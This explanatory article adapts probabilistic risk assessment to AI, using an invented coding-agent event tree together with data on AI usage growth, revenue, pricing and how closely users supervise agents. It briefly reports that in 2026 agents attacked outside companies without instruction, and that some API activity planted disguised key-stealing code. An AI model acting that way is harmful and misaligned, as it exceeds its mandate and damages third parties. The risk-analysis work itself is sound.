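# AI capability, wider use and the frequency of initiating events in risk models

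## Initiating events, frequency and failure probability

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a complex system will cause serious harm when there are few or no past accidents to count. Engineers developed it for spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear reactors. An analyst picks an event that could start an accident, called the *initiating event*, and lists the protections that stand between it and the harm. The analyst then estimates how often the event happens and how likely each protection is to fail, and multiplies these estimates. In a reactor, the initiating event might be a burst cooling pipe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an initiating event as "a challenge to plant operation" in its glossary entry *Top event*. Several groups now apply the same calculation to AI, where the initiating event is either a harmful action by an AI system or an attack that a person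 launches with one.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a widely used definition of risk, based on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario is recorded as a triplet of description, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence" because it gives a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same risk whenever their products are equal. To address the criticism that no list of scenarios is ever complete, they proposed adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and estimating its likelihood like any other, starting from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

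The method's first large use was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed with a staff of about 60 over three years. Reactors of the type they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melted core, so the team had no such accidents to count and had to build its estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves, pipes and operators. Earlier safety analysts had specified enough spare equipment to cope with a chosen accident but had not considered what would happen if all of it failed. According to *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability.

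The study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of operating a reactor. It was criticized so heavily that the Commission disavowed its executive summary, and according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), only a major reactor accident kept the study from becoming irrelevant. Kaplan and Garrick note that the official review committee's main criticism concerned how uncertain the results were. The idea of breaking an accident that has never happened into smaller failures survived the criticism.

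### An event tree for a coding agent

The central tool is the event tree. It begins with the initiating event and branches at each protection, one branch for success and one for failure, until every path has reached an outcome. (A fault tree runs the other way: it begins with a failure, say of the pumps, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.)

Suppose a software company gives 50,000 tasks a year to a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on the company's computers. The numbers here are invented. In one task out of 5,000, the agent issues a command that would wipe customer data. An engineer must approve any command that touches live data, and she mistakenly approves one in ten of these destructive commands. The company also backs up its data every night, but one time in twenty the backup is unusable.

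| Human check | Backup | Outcome | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the command | Not needed | No data lost | 9 |
| Misses it | Restores the data | A few hours' outage | 0.95 |
| Misses it | Fails | Data gone for good | 0.05 |

*Exposure* is the amount of AI use that could lead to harm, usually counted in tasks per year. In this example, it is 50,000 tasks per year. The *harmful-action probability* is the chance that one task produces an action that would cause harm if nothing stopped it, here one in 5,000. Multiplying the two gives the *initiating-event frequency*, the expected number of initiating events per year, which here is ten.

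A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop an initiating event from ending in harm. The engineer's check and the backup are safeguards, as would be a permission limit that kept the agent away from live data. A *demand* is an occasion when a safeguard is needed. The engineer may read thousands of harmless commands a year, but there are only ten demands on her check and one on the backup.

The *conditional failure probability* is the chance that the safeguards fail, given that an initiating event has happened. Here it is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. Nuclear regulators use a close counterpart, the conditional core damage probability, to judge how serious an actual event at a plant was, as the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* notes. The basic equation follows:

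harms per year = initiating-event frequency × conditional failure probability

For the coding agent that is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, or one permanent loss of data every twenty years on average.

The probability at every branch is conditional on the events before it. The backup's one-in-twenty failure rate has to hold in the cases where the engineer has already approved the bad command, and those cases may not be typical. If half of the bad commands she approves also delete the backups, the backup fails in 52.5 per cent of its demands, and the company should expect a permanent loss about every two years. Rasmussen's team met the same difficulty in their illustrative tree for a burst pipe. Four protections follow the break: electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactive material, and the containment building. Each can work or fail, which gives sixteen paths. But emergency cooling and the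 systems that remove radioactive material both need power, so a power failure settles the outcome of the later branches. The team therefore cut the tree to seven paths, and the probability of the path with a power failure has just two factors, the probabilities of the pipe break and the loss of power.

### Frequency against probability

The basic equation multiplies a frequency by a probability. The probability lies between 0 and 1, but the frequency is a count per unit of time and can be any size, such as ten initiating events a year. Their product is also a frequency, so harms per year can exceed 1 as well.

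If events arrive independently at a steady rate of f per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−f). When f is very small, this probability is nearly equal to the frequency. For the coding agent's 0.05 permanent losses a year, it is 0.049. For its ten initiating events a year, it is 0.99995, and it would still be about 1 for a hundred or a thousand. Using the probability of an initiating event in place of the frequency therefore leaves out every event after the first.

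The Reactor Safety Study dealt with probabilities low enough that this causes little error. It multiplied a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years by the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, which gave a one in 200 chance of a core melt per year. In the terms above, the 100 reactors are the exposure, and one reactor-year corresponds to a task.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability differently. For them, a frequency is the result of repeated trials, a fact about the world even when the trials are only imagined, and a probability is a degree of belief. In their example of a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly, the true frequency is the average number of shutdowns per year if the plant could run for millions of years. Nobody knows that number, so the analyst draws a probability curve over its possible values and updates the curve with Bayes' theorem as the plant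 logs its shutdowns. In the same way, the software company could hold that the frequency of bad commands is probably near ten a year and, with 90 per cent confidence, below thirty. A year's log would then narrow the range. But the imagined millions of years assume an unchanging plant, and the company may replace its AI model several times before the log is long enough to narrow the range much.

The basic equation also leaves out the size of the harm. It counts permanent losses of data without distinguishing the loss of an afternoon's test records from the loss of a hospital's patient files. *Stakes* means how much harm a task could do if it went wrong. The reactor study accounted for size by giving a frequency for each level of damage, about one accident in 3 million reactor-years with ten or more early deaths and one in 100 million with a thousand or more.

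### Risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) applied the nuclear method to AI and found that a central part of it, combining the failure rates of a system's components, does not transfer. Engineers can do this for a power grid because they can look up how often its generators, lines and breakers fail. A neural network has no such parts, its behaviour changes with every round of further training, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. The researchers therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in bands, each spanning about an order of magnitude, and to record their reasoning for each.

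*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, defines risk as the product of three terms: how often something triggers a sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. The first two terms are those of the basic equation under other names. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk from attackers with little or no AI. Then they ask experts how far a model with a given benchmark score would shift each term, and run simulations to calculate how the experts' uncertainty affects the total. They describe quantitative risk modelling for AI as "still in its infancy", and concede that data on harm directly traceable to AI are too scarce for anyone to check such models properly.

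*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the September 2026 report of a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what a state-of-the-art risk model for AI would be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods. Consensus is lacking partly because nobody can test a candidate model. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Researchers also disagree about the form a model should take. Some build event trees, while others prefer Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each uncertain quantity can depend on several others.

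The workshop report also notes that most current risk models assume their parameters vary independently. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. Modelers could estimate how each pair of parameters varies together, but five parameters make ten pairs and ten make 45, and there is hardly any evidence for each pair. This is a fair reason to keep risk models small, but it does not justify treating the remaining parameters as unrelated.

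### Where capability enters

*Capability* means the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, measured by benchmarks or by the length of task it can handle. Analysts who update a risk estimate for a more capable model tend to revise the failure probability but not the initiating-event frequency. They reasonably ask whether the new model's mistakes are harder for a reviewer to spot, or whether an attacker who uses it is more likely to get past the defences.

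The habit comes partly from what developers measure. Murray and colleagues criticize developers' safety frameworks for setting thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the risk itself. The habit is also partly built into the formulas. The one that Murray and colleagues quote from Wisakanto's group multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that harm follows. None of these probabilities can exceed 1, so once misuse is certain, the formula gives the same answer for two misuses a year as for two thousand. This matters little for a catastrophe that could happen only once, but it matters a great deal for the coding agent.

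Suppose the company switches to a better model. Its bad commands look more plausible, so the engineer now misses one in five, and the conditional failure probability doubles to 0.01. If nothing else changes, the company should expect 0.1 permanent losses a year. But the company bought the better model to use it more, and now gives it 200,000 tasks a year. If the harmful-action probability has halved, to one in 10,000, there are 20 initiating events a year and 0.2 permanent losses, twice what the analyst predicted. If the new model errs only once in 50,000 tasks, there are 4 initiating events and 0.04 losses, fewer than before the switch. An analyst who revises only the failure probability is wrong in both cases, and in the second predicts a rise in losses when they fall.

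Autonomy and stakes may also change at the same time. *Autonomy* is how much an AI system does without a person approving or checking each step. A company that trusts its new model may drop the engineer's approval, which removes a safeguard from the tree. It may also let the agent work on systems that were once off limits, where failures would do more harm.

Rasmussen's team had already seen that the failure rate can change with exposure. Asked for the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 with 1,000 reactors running, they refused to multiply the 1975 rate by 1,000. They argued that experience with cars and aircraft generally shows accidents per unit falling as more units come into use. They based their expectation for reactors on other industries, and whether AI follows the same pattern has to be measured.

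Two more terms describe AI's effect on attacks. *Volume uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the number of attacks attempted, so it applies to the initiating-event frequency. *Efficacy uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. It applies to the conditional failure probability, because an attack succeeds when the target's safeguards fail. In its models of cyberattacks, SaferAI separately estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the chance of success at each step.

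The separation guards against *double counting*, in which one effect of capability enters two terms of the same risk calculation. Suppose criminals attempt 40 attacks a year on an industry and 5 per cent succeed, giving two successful attacks. If AI triples the attempts and doubles the success rate, twelve succeed. An analyst who sees only the totals finds a sixfold rise and may record it all as efficacy uplift. If a colleague then also applies a threefold volume uplift taken from another source, their joint model predicts 36 successful attacks a year, three times the true figure.

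## How much more AI is used as models improve

In the coding-agent example, the software company quadrupled the number of tasks it gave the agent when it bought a better model. The figure is fictional, but a real company's use could grow that much for several reasons. A better model completes jobs that the old one got wrong, so more jobs are worth giving to it. Any given level of ability also gets cheaper, so more trivial jobs become worth paying for. Employees who had no use for the old model start using the new one, and those who already used the old one find more uses.

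Exposure is the number of users multiplied by the number of tasks each sets in a year. Estimating the two separately is useful because the number of users has a ceiling (a company has only so many employees), while tasks per user can keep rising after everyone has an account. New users may also have problems more often than experienced ones. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, is based on a model's reading of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, the session ended in verifiable success 15 per cent of the time, against 28 to 33 per cent for users of intermediate skill or better. Failed sessions are rarely harmful, but a thousand extra tasks from new users probably carry more risk than a thousand from experienced ones.

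The same study gives some indication of which kinds of work people have started giving to AI. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and running it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and the combined share for writing and data analysis doubled to about 20 per cent. Outside software occupations, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law. These shares do not show how many tasks people set in total, or whether the changes came from existing users trying new kinds of work or new users bringing different work. Anthropic also excluded automated use, in which no person types the prompts, and describes such use as a substantial part of all activity.

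### Users and revenue in 2025 and 2026

The most familiar measure of AI use is the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, lists OpenAI's published counts of 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in October 2026. Growth slowed from more than threefold in the first year to 1.5-fold in the second.

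Revenue has grown much faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026), which summarizes the company's October filing for a stock-market listing.

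| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | 800 million (October) | 1.2 billion (September–October) | 1.5-fold | IT之家 |
| OpenAI revenue run rate | $13 billion (August) | over $40 billion (August) | 3-fold | You and Bye |
| Anthropic revenue, January to June | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold | Financial Express |
| Anthropic customers worth $100,000 or more a year | over 950 (September) | over 11,900 (September) | 12-fold | Financial Express |

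The share of firms that use AI at all is rising slowest. Ramp, a corporate-card company, counts the businesses whose card and invoice payments include AI tools. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) puts Ramp's figure for August 2026 at 56.1 per cent, up 0.4 points in a month. At that pace it would rise about five points in a year, while the revenue of the firms selling AI tools multiplies.

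If revenue grows faster than the number of users, each user must be spending more on average. Anthropic's filing includes a direct measure of this, net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives it as about 900 per cent, so those customers together spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. According to the figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, about thirteen times that of a year before. If the two measures cover comparable customers and periods, roughly 70 per cent of the company's revenue now comes from customers it already had. Many of the 11,900 large customers in the table must then be existing customers whose spending has risen past $100,000.

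Spending is also very uneven. According to the research firm Sacra, the 11,900 large customers brought in 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over twelve months, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The average was about $2.2 million for each large customer and $230 for each small one. A risk model that measured exposure by counting customers would give a bank with thousands of agents the same weight as a student with one subscription.

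The evidence that each person is using AI more is weaker for OpenAI. Its paying users rose from about 35 million in mid-2025 (a press estimate) to over 100 million in December 2026, according to IT之家. Part of its revenue growth must therefore have come from people who started paying, some of whom may be setting no more tasks than they did for free.

### How demand responds to price and quality

Economists can estimate some of these responses with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter publishes each model's price and the number of tokens the model processes. Tokens are the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure usage.

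*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. Buyers still paid about a dollar per million input tokens throughout 2025 because they kept moving to better models. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on a benchmark index in January and 0.44 in December, when the best model scored just over 0.7.

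*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices. The price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices show no clear fall. Flagships now include reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. The two findings are compatible because a buyer who needs only the ability of 2023 models now pays next to nothing for it, even though one who always wants the newest flagship saves little.

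Demirer and colleagues estimated how much more people use AI models when the price drops by comparing companies that sell the same open-source model. Anyone with enough chips can host such a model, so on a given day several providers offer an identical product at different prices. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use that goes with a 1 per cent change in price. A crude comparison across all models gave an elasticity of −0.55, but good models both cost more and sell more, which hides some of the effect of price. Comparing providers of the same model gave −1.08. Also adjusting for each provider's usual popularity and each model's day-to-day fluctuations gave −1.11, meaning that when a provider cut its price by 1 per cent, its token use rose by about 1.1 per cent.

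Much of that rise is business taken from other providers of the same model, which adds nothing to total exposure. OpenRouter's software also steers some requests towards cheaper providers, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' decisions. Lisk (2026) estimated an elasticity of −0.78 for the average product on the same marketplace. Demirer and colleagues infer that the elasticity of the whole market is well below 1 in size. They read this as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total.

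The threshold of 1 determines whether a price cut raises total spending, but it has no special importance for a risk model, because exposure rises at any elasticity below zero. If the market's elasticity were −0.5, a tenfold price cut would multiply token use by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, while spending fell by about two thirds. This calculation applies an estimate from small daily price differences to a very large cut, and the true response could be bigger. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms take time to decide how far to rely on AI, so yearly price falls may increase use much more than daily ones.

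The effect of model quality on use is harder to find. When Demirer and colleagues marked major model releases on a chart of total tokens, the total stayed close to its trend except after the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model. They also compared use in the 20 days before and after individual launches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when it came out in February 2025, gained almost exactly the use that its predecessor lost. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, launched the same month, was fast and cheap but much less capable than the best models, and its use seemed to add to that of other models rather than replace it.

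On this evidence, a better flagship model at first takes over the old one's work without changing exposure. A risk analyst would therefore revise the probability of harmful action on the day of the switch and the exposure over the following months. But 20 days is too short for a company to reorganize its work around a new model, and dozens of releases could together produce a smooth upward trend. The data may also be unrepresentative, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software firms and nearly half their tokens go to programming.

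Model quality matters more for some tasks than for others. Programmers on OpenRouter chose models with an average score of 0.51 on the index, while translation users chose models averaging 0.32, although far better ones were available. An improvement at the frontier should therefore add coding tasks long before it adds translations, so applying one growth rate to every kind of exposure will be wrong for at least one of them.

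### Growth in revenue per point of capability

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to link use to capability more directly. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the group fitted the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score.

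Tenfold revenue growth over 15 points is about 17 per cent growth per point (10^(1/15) ≈ 1.17). Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the fit implies that revenue grows about 8.6-fold a year. If tasks grew in step with revenue, the fictional software company's tasks would quadruple after a gain of nine points, which takes a little under eight months at that rate.

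The forecasters do not expect 17 per cent a point to last. Their median for current revenue growth is five- to sevenfold a year, which comes to 11 to 14 per cent a point if the index rises 15 points a year, as they assume. They also warn that the fit ignores other drivers of revenue, such as profit margins and the share of a company's computing power that serves customers, and that the true curve may not be exponential.

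The relation is loose, as the same arithmetic gives very different rates for the two developers. In a year when the frontier rose by about 14 points, OpenAI's revenue tripled, or grew 8 per cent a point, and Anthropic's first-half revenue grew fourteenfold, or 21 per cent a point. After a ten-point improvement, the lower rate would multiply exposure by 2.2 and the higher rate by 6.6.

Even a reliable figure for revenue would be a poor count of tasks, because revenue is a product of several quantities:

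revenue = paying customers × tasks per customer × tokens per task × price per token

Tokens per task are rising. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that customers deploy agents that take more steps, and that consumers also use more tokens per task. Revenue may therefore double without any increase in the number of tasks. Anthropic's costs also suggest that its revenue has grown faster than its number of tasks. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly fifteen times that of a year earlier, while spending on computing was four times as high. If tasks had also risen fifteenfold, the computing cost of each task would have had to fall by nearly three quarters. Better chips and software could have achieved that, but a smaller rise in tasks fits the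 figures just as well.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. About eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so their tasks don't appear in revenue, and a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten tasks as for a thousand. Revenue is also hard to compare between developers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports some sales gross where its peers report them net, which inflates its figures relative to theirs. The sizes of all these errors are unknown, so the 17 per cent is a starting guess for the growth of exposure and could be too high or too low.

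Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Much of this may be rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, which harms Anthropic's business more than it endangers the public. But this use is still of special interest to a risk model because it grew along with the rest, and a fixed percentage of a much larger total means many more tasks from customers who break the rules.

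### Whether capability is the cause

Capability and revenue have both risen steadily since 2024, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly. Revenue plotted against the capability index would look much the same if AI were spreading through offices as email once did, at a pace that didn't depend on capability. The useful evidence comes from times when capability and use diverged, or when something else changed at the same time.

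GPT-5 was released in August 2025. ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn after a backlash from users and stiffer competition, and the service reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). ChatGPT had added 300 million weekly users in the five months to July 2025, but it added 200 million from October 2025 to August 2026, although the frontier score kept rising.

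Product design also affects how much AI is used. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave free accounts a better default model and removed their limit on text messages. ChatGPT then gained 200 million weekly users in about two months, but the count doesn't separate users who came for the better model from those who came for the unlimited messages. The effects of model and product are harder to separate for Claude Code, which reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The same models had been available without Claude Code, so in that sense the product created the demand, but a coding agent built on the models of 2023 would have had few buyers.

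Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose 26-fold, from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Its revenue grew more slowly. Some of this spending probably went to partners who resell its models, and that part would be more a result of higher sales than a cause.

The supply of computing power may be the most difficult rival explanation for growing use, because it both affects use and depends on it. A developer that is short of chips has to ration its customers, so new data centres increase use even when the model has not improved. Revenue from customers also pays for the computing that trains the next model, so heavier use leads to higher capability as well as resulting from it. Anthropic has signed named computing contracts worth roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu.

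Use can also fall if capable models behave badly. In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside companies without being told to, and Fortune suggests that the loss of trust might slow adoption. A capability also adds no public exposure if its developer withholds it. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol, a nearly equal model at a fifth of the price, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026).

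An analyst can forecast next year's exposure from the growth in use per capability point, provided that marketing, computing supply and other factors keep growing as they have. Deciding whether to hold back a model requires knowing how much of that growth capability causes, and the available figures give only an upper range for this. If most of the growth comes from habit and new data centres, exposure will keep rising even if only the old model is available.

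### Which tasks to count

Even when the cause of the growth is known, its size depends on which stage of work is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Much of the extra code had not led to more finished products.

The count used in a risk model should match the initiating event. An agent could wipe customer data whenever it runs commands, whether or not its work is ever released. If the fictional company's agent activity grows by the full 180 per cent, its 50,000 tasks become 140,000. At one destructive command in 5,000 tasks, the company should expect 28 initiating events a year, up from ten. An analyst who used the growth in releases instead would expect 13. But if the initiating event is a faulty program reaching customers, releases are the right count, and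 using the 180 per cent would overstate the growth in exposure sixfold.

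## How much autonomy and responsibility users hand over

Risk can grow even when the number of tasks stays the same. Suppose the fictional software company gives its coding agent 50,000 tasks this year and the same number next year. If next year's tasks run longer, or the engineer checks fewer of the agent's commands, the agent has more autonomy. If the agent starts to work on more important data, the stakes are higher. A company can change autonomy or stakes separately. An agent that sends meeting reminders can safely run all day without supervision, while one that fetches a patient's records each time a nurse asks has little autonomy but could do serious harm.

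Autonomy enters the risk calculation in two places. An agent that runs longer takes more actions per task, which raises the harmful-action probability. If each action has a chance q of being harmful and a task takes n actions, the chance for the task is 1 − (1 − q)^n, or about n × q when that product is small. Fewer checks raise the conditional failure probability. Stakes affect neither of these terms, so the basic equation needs a third factor:

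expected harm per year = initiating-event frequency × conditional failure probability × average harm per event

In the coding-agent example, one task in 5,000 produced a destructive command, the engineer missed one in ten of these, and the backup failed one time in twenty. Suppose also that a task takes 40 actions and that each permanent loss destroys the records of 1,000 customers. The table makes three changes, first one at a time and then all together.

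| Change | Initiating events per year | Conditional failure probability | Permanent losses per year | Customer records lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 80 actions per task instead of 40 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Engineer checks only half the commands | 10 | 0.0275 | 0.275 | 275 |
| 3,000 records per loss instead of 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 150 |
| All three | 20 | 0.0275 | 0.55 | 1,650 |

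The three changes together multiply the expected loss by 33, although the company set no more tasks than before. Halving the checks raises it most because the engineer had been stopping nine in ten destructive commands.

### How much users supervise their agents

The most detailed figures on autonomy come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from beginning to end, but nearly all of those sessions involve programming. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running one command. The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot link separate calls into sessions.

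The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

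This growth had little effect on the total amount of work that agents did unsupervised. A thousand turns of median length take 12.5 hours, so adding 20 minutes to the longest one increases the total by less than 3 per cent. The true increase is somewhat larger, because the turns beyond the 99.9th percentile are longer still. The growth matters much more to the few users whose agents work this way. If a company moves its agent from one-minute to 45-minute turns, the agent could take many times more actions per turn, while the average across all users hardly changes.

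Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides a job among several sub-agents can take more actions in less time. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from holidays and swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks.

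Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action unless they turned this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. If the software company's engineer followed the same pattern, the chance that she fails to stop a destructive command would rise from 0.28 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) to 0.46 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1). Permanent losses would rise from 0.14 to 0.23 a year, even though the model and its tasks stayed the same.

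Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted to supervise it less from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That may be a good way to supervise programming, but in a risk model an interruption is a weaker safeguard than an approval, because it can come too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. About 32 per cent supply technical context or corrections, 17 per cent happen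 because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happen because the user has had enough help. Even if users watching the agent stopped 9 per cent of the destructive commands in sessions without approval, the engineer's 0.46 would fall only to 0.42.

Claude Code stops to ask the user questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and about 11 per cent of its stops are requests for approval or confirmation. These questions are useful, but they depend on the same model that makes the errors. If the model mistakes a live database for a test copy, it is unlikely to ask before deleting it.

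For the API data, Anthropic had Claude read each tool call in context and judge whether a person was involved. Claude found some human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73 per cent of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The researchers checked Claude's judgments and found that it sometimes reported a person when there was none but was nearly always right when it reported that no one was involved. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper bounds on what is visible in the calls, although customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

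The gap between simple and complex tasks matters more for a risk model than the overall average. On these figures, 33 per cent of calls on complex tasks run without human involvement, against 13 per cent on simple ones. Anthropic's explanations are that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, probably set more of the complex tasks. If better models lead people to attempt more complex work, the average level of supervision will fall even if people supervise each kind of task as they do now.

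### Weightier tasks

Only 0.8 per cent of the API tool calls appeared to be irreversible, but they can still add up. If the software company's agent takes 40 actions in each of 50,000 tasks a year and 0.8 per cent of them are irreversible, it takes 16,000 irreversible actions a year. Most would do no harm, since Anthropic counts ordinary actions such as sending an email to a customer as irreversible.

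Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. One of the riskiest groups, planting disguised code that steals access keys, averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, but Anthropic suspects that much of this activity was security testing.

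Averages like these can stay low while the stakes rise quickly. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's tasks involve a database of 100,000 customers and the rest involve 100 customers each. An average of 1,099 customers are then at risk per task. If the large database's share of tasks grows to 2 per cent, the average nearly doubles to 2,098, although 98 per cent of tasks still involve only 100 customers. Anthropic's method could miss such a change because it leaves out any group of actions that too few customers perform. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Anthropic expects the risks to grow as agents move into fields such as finance, where a mistake can cost more than a software bug.

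The evidence on how stakes change over time is indirect. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and found the average value rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimates for building, operating and fixing software each rose by about a third or more. But a freelancer's price mostly reflects skill and time, so a cheap job, such as changing one setting on a hospital's server, can still be dangerous. The rising share of sessions that deploy and run software is probably a better warning for risk analysts than the rising prices, because mistakes in that work can reach live systems immediately.

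The June study also reports the number of actions per prompt, which is closer to what a risk model needs than turn length. The average was about ten. In about 2 per cent of sessions it was over 100, and in one session in 2,300 it was over 500. Experts at a task set off about 12 actions per prompt and novices about five, while sessions in which Claude made most of the planning decisions averaged about 16. An expert's prompt therefore gives the agent more than twice as many chances to do something harmful as a novice's, although the expert may be better at preventing it.

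### The lag behind capability

The longest Claude Code turns in Anthropic's data grew smoothly in late 2025, without jumps when new models came out. The researchers argue that each release should have produced a jump if capability alone determined autonomy. They conclude that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code also contributed, and that existing models could work more independently than users let them. They call this gap a "deployment overhang".

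The smooth line could be the sum of slow responses to many releases, as could the steady trend in OpenRouter's total tokens. The figures rule out a large immediate effect of capability on turn length but provide little evidence for or against a slow one.

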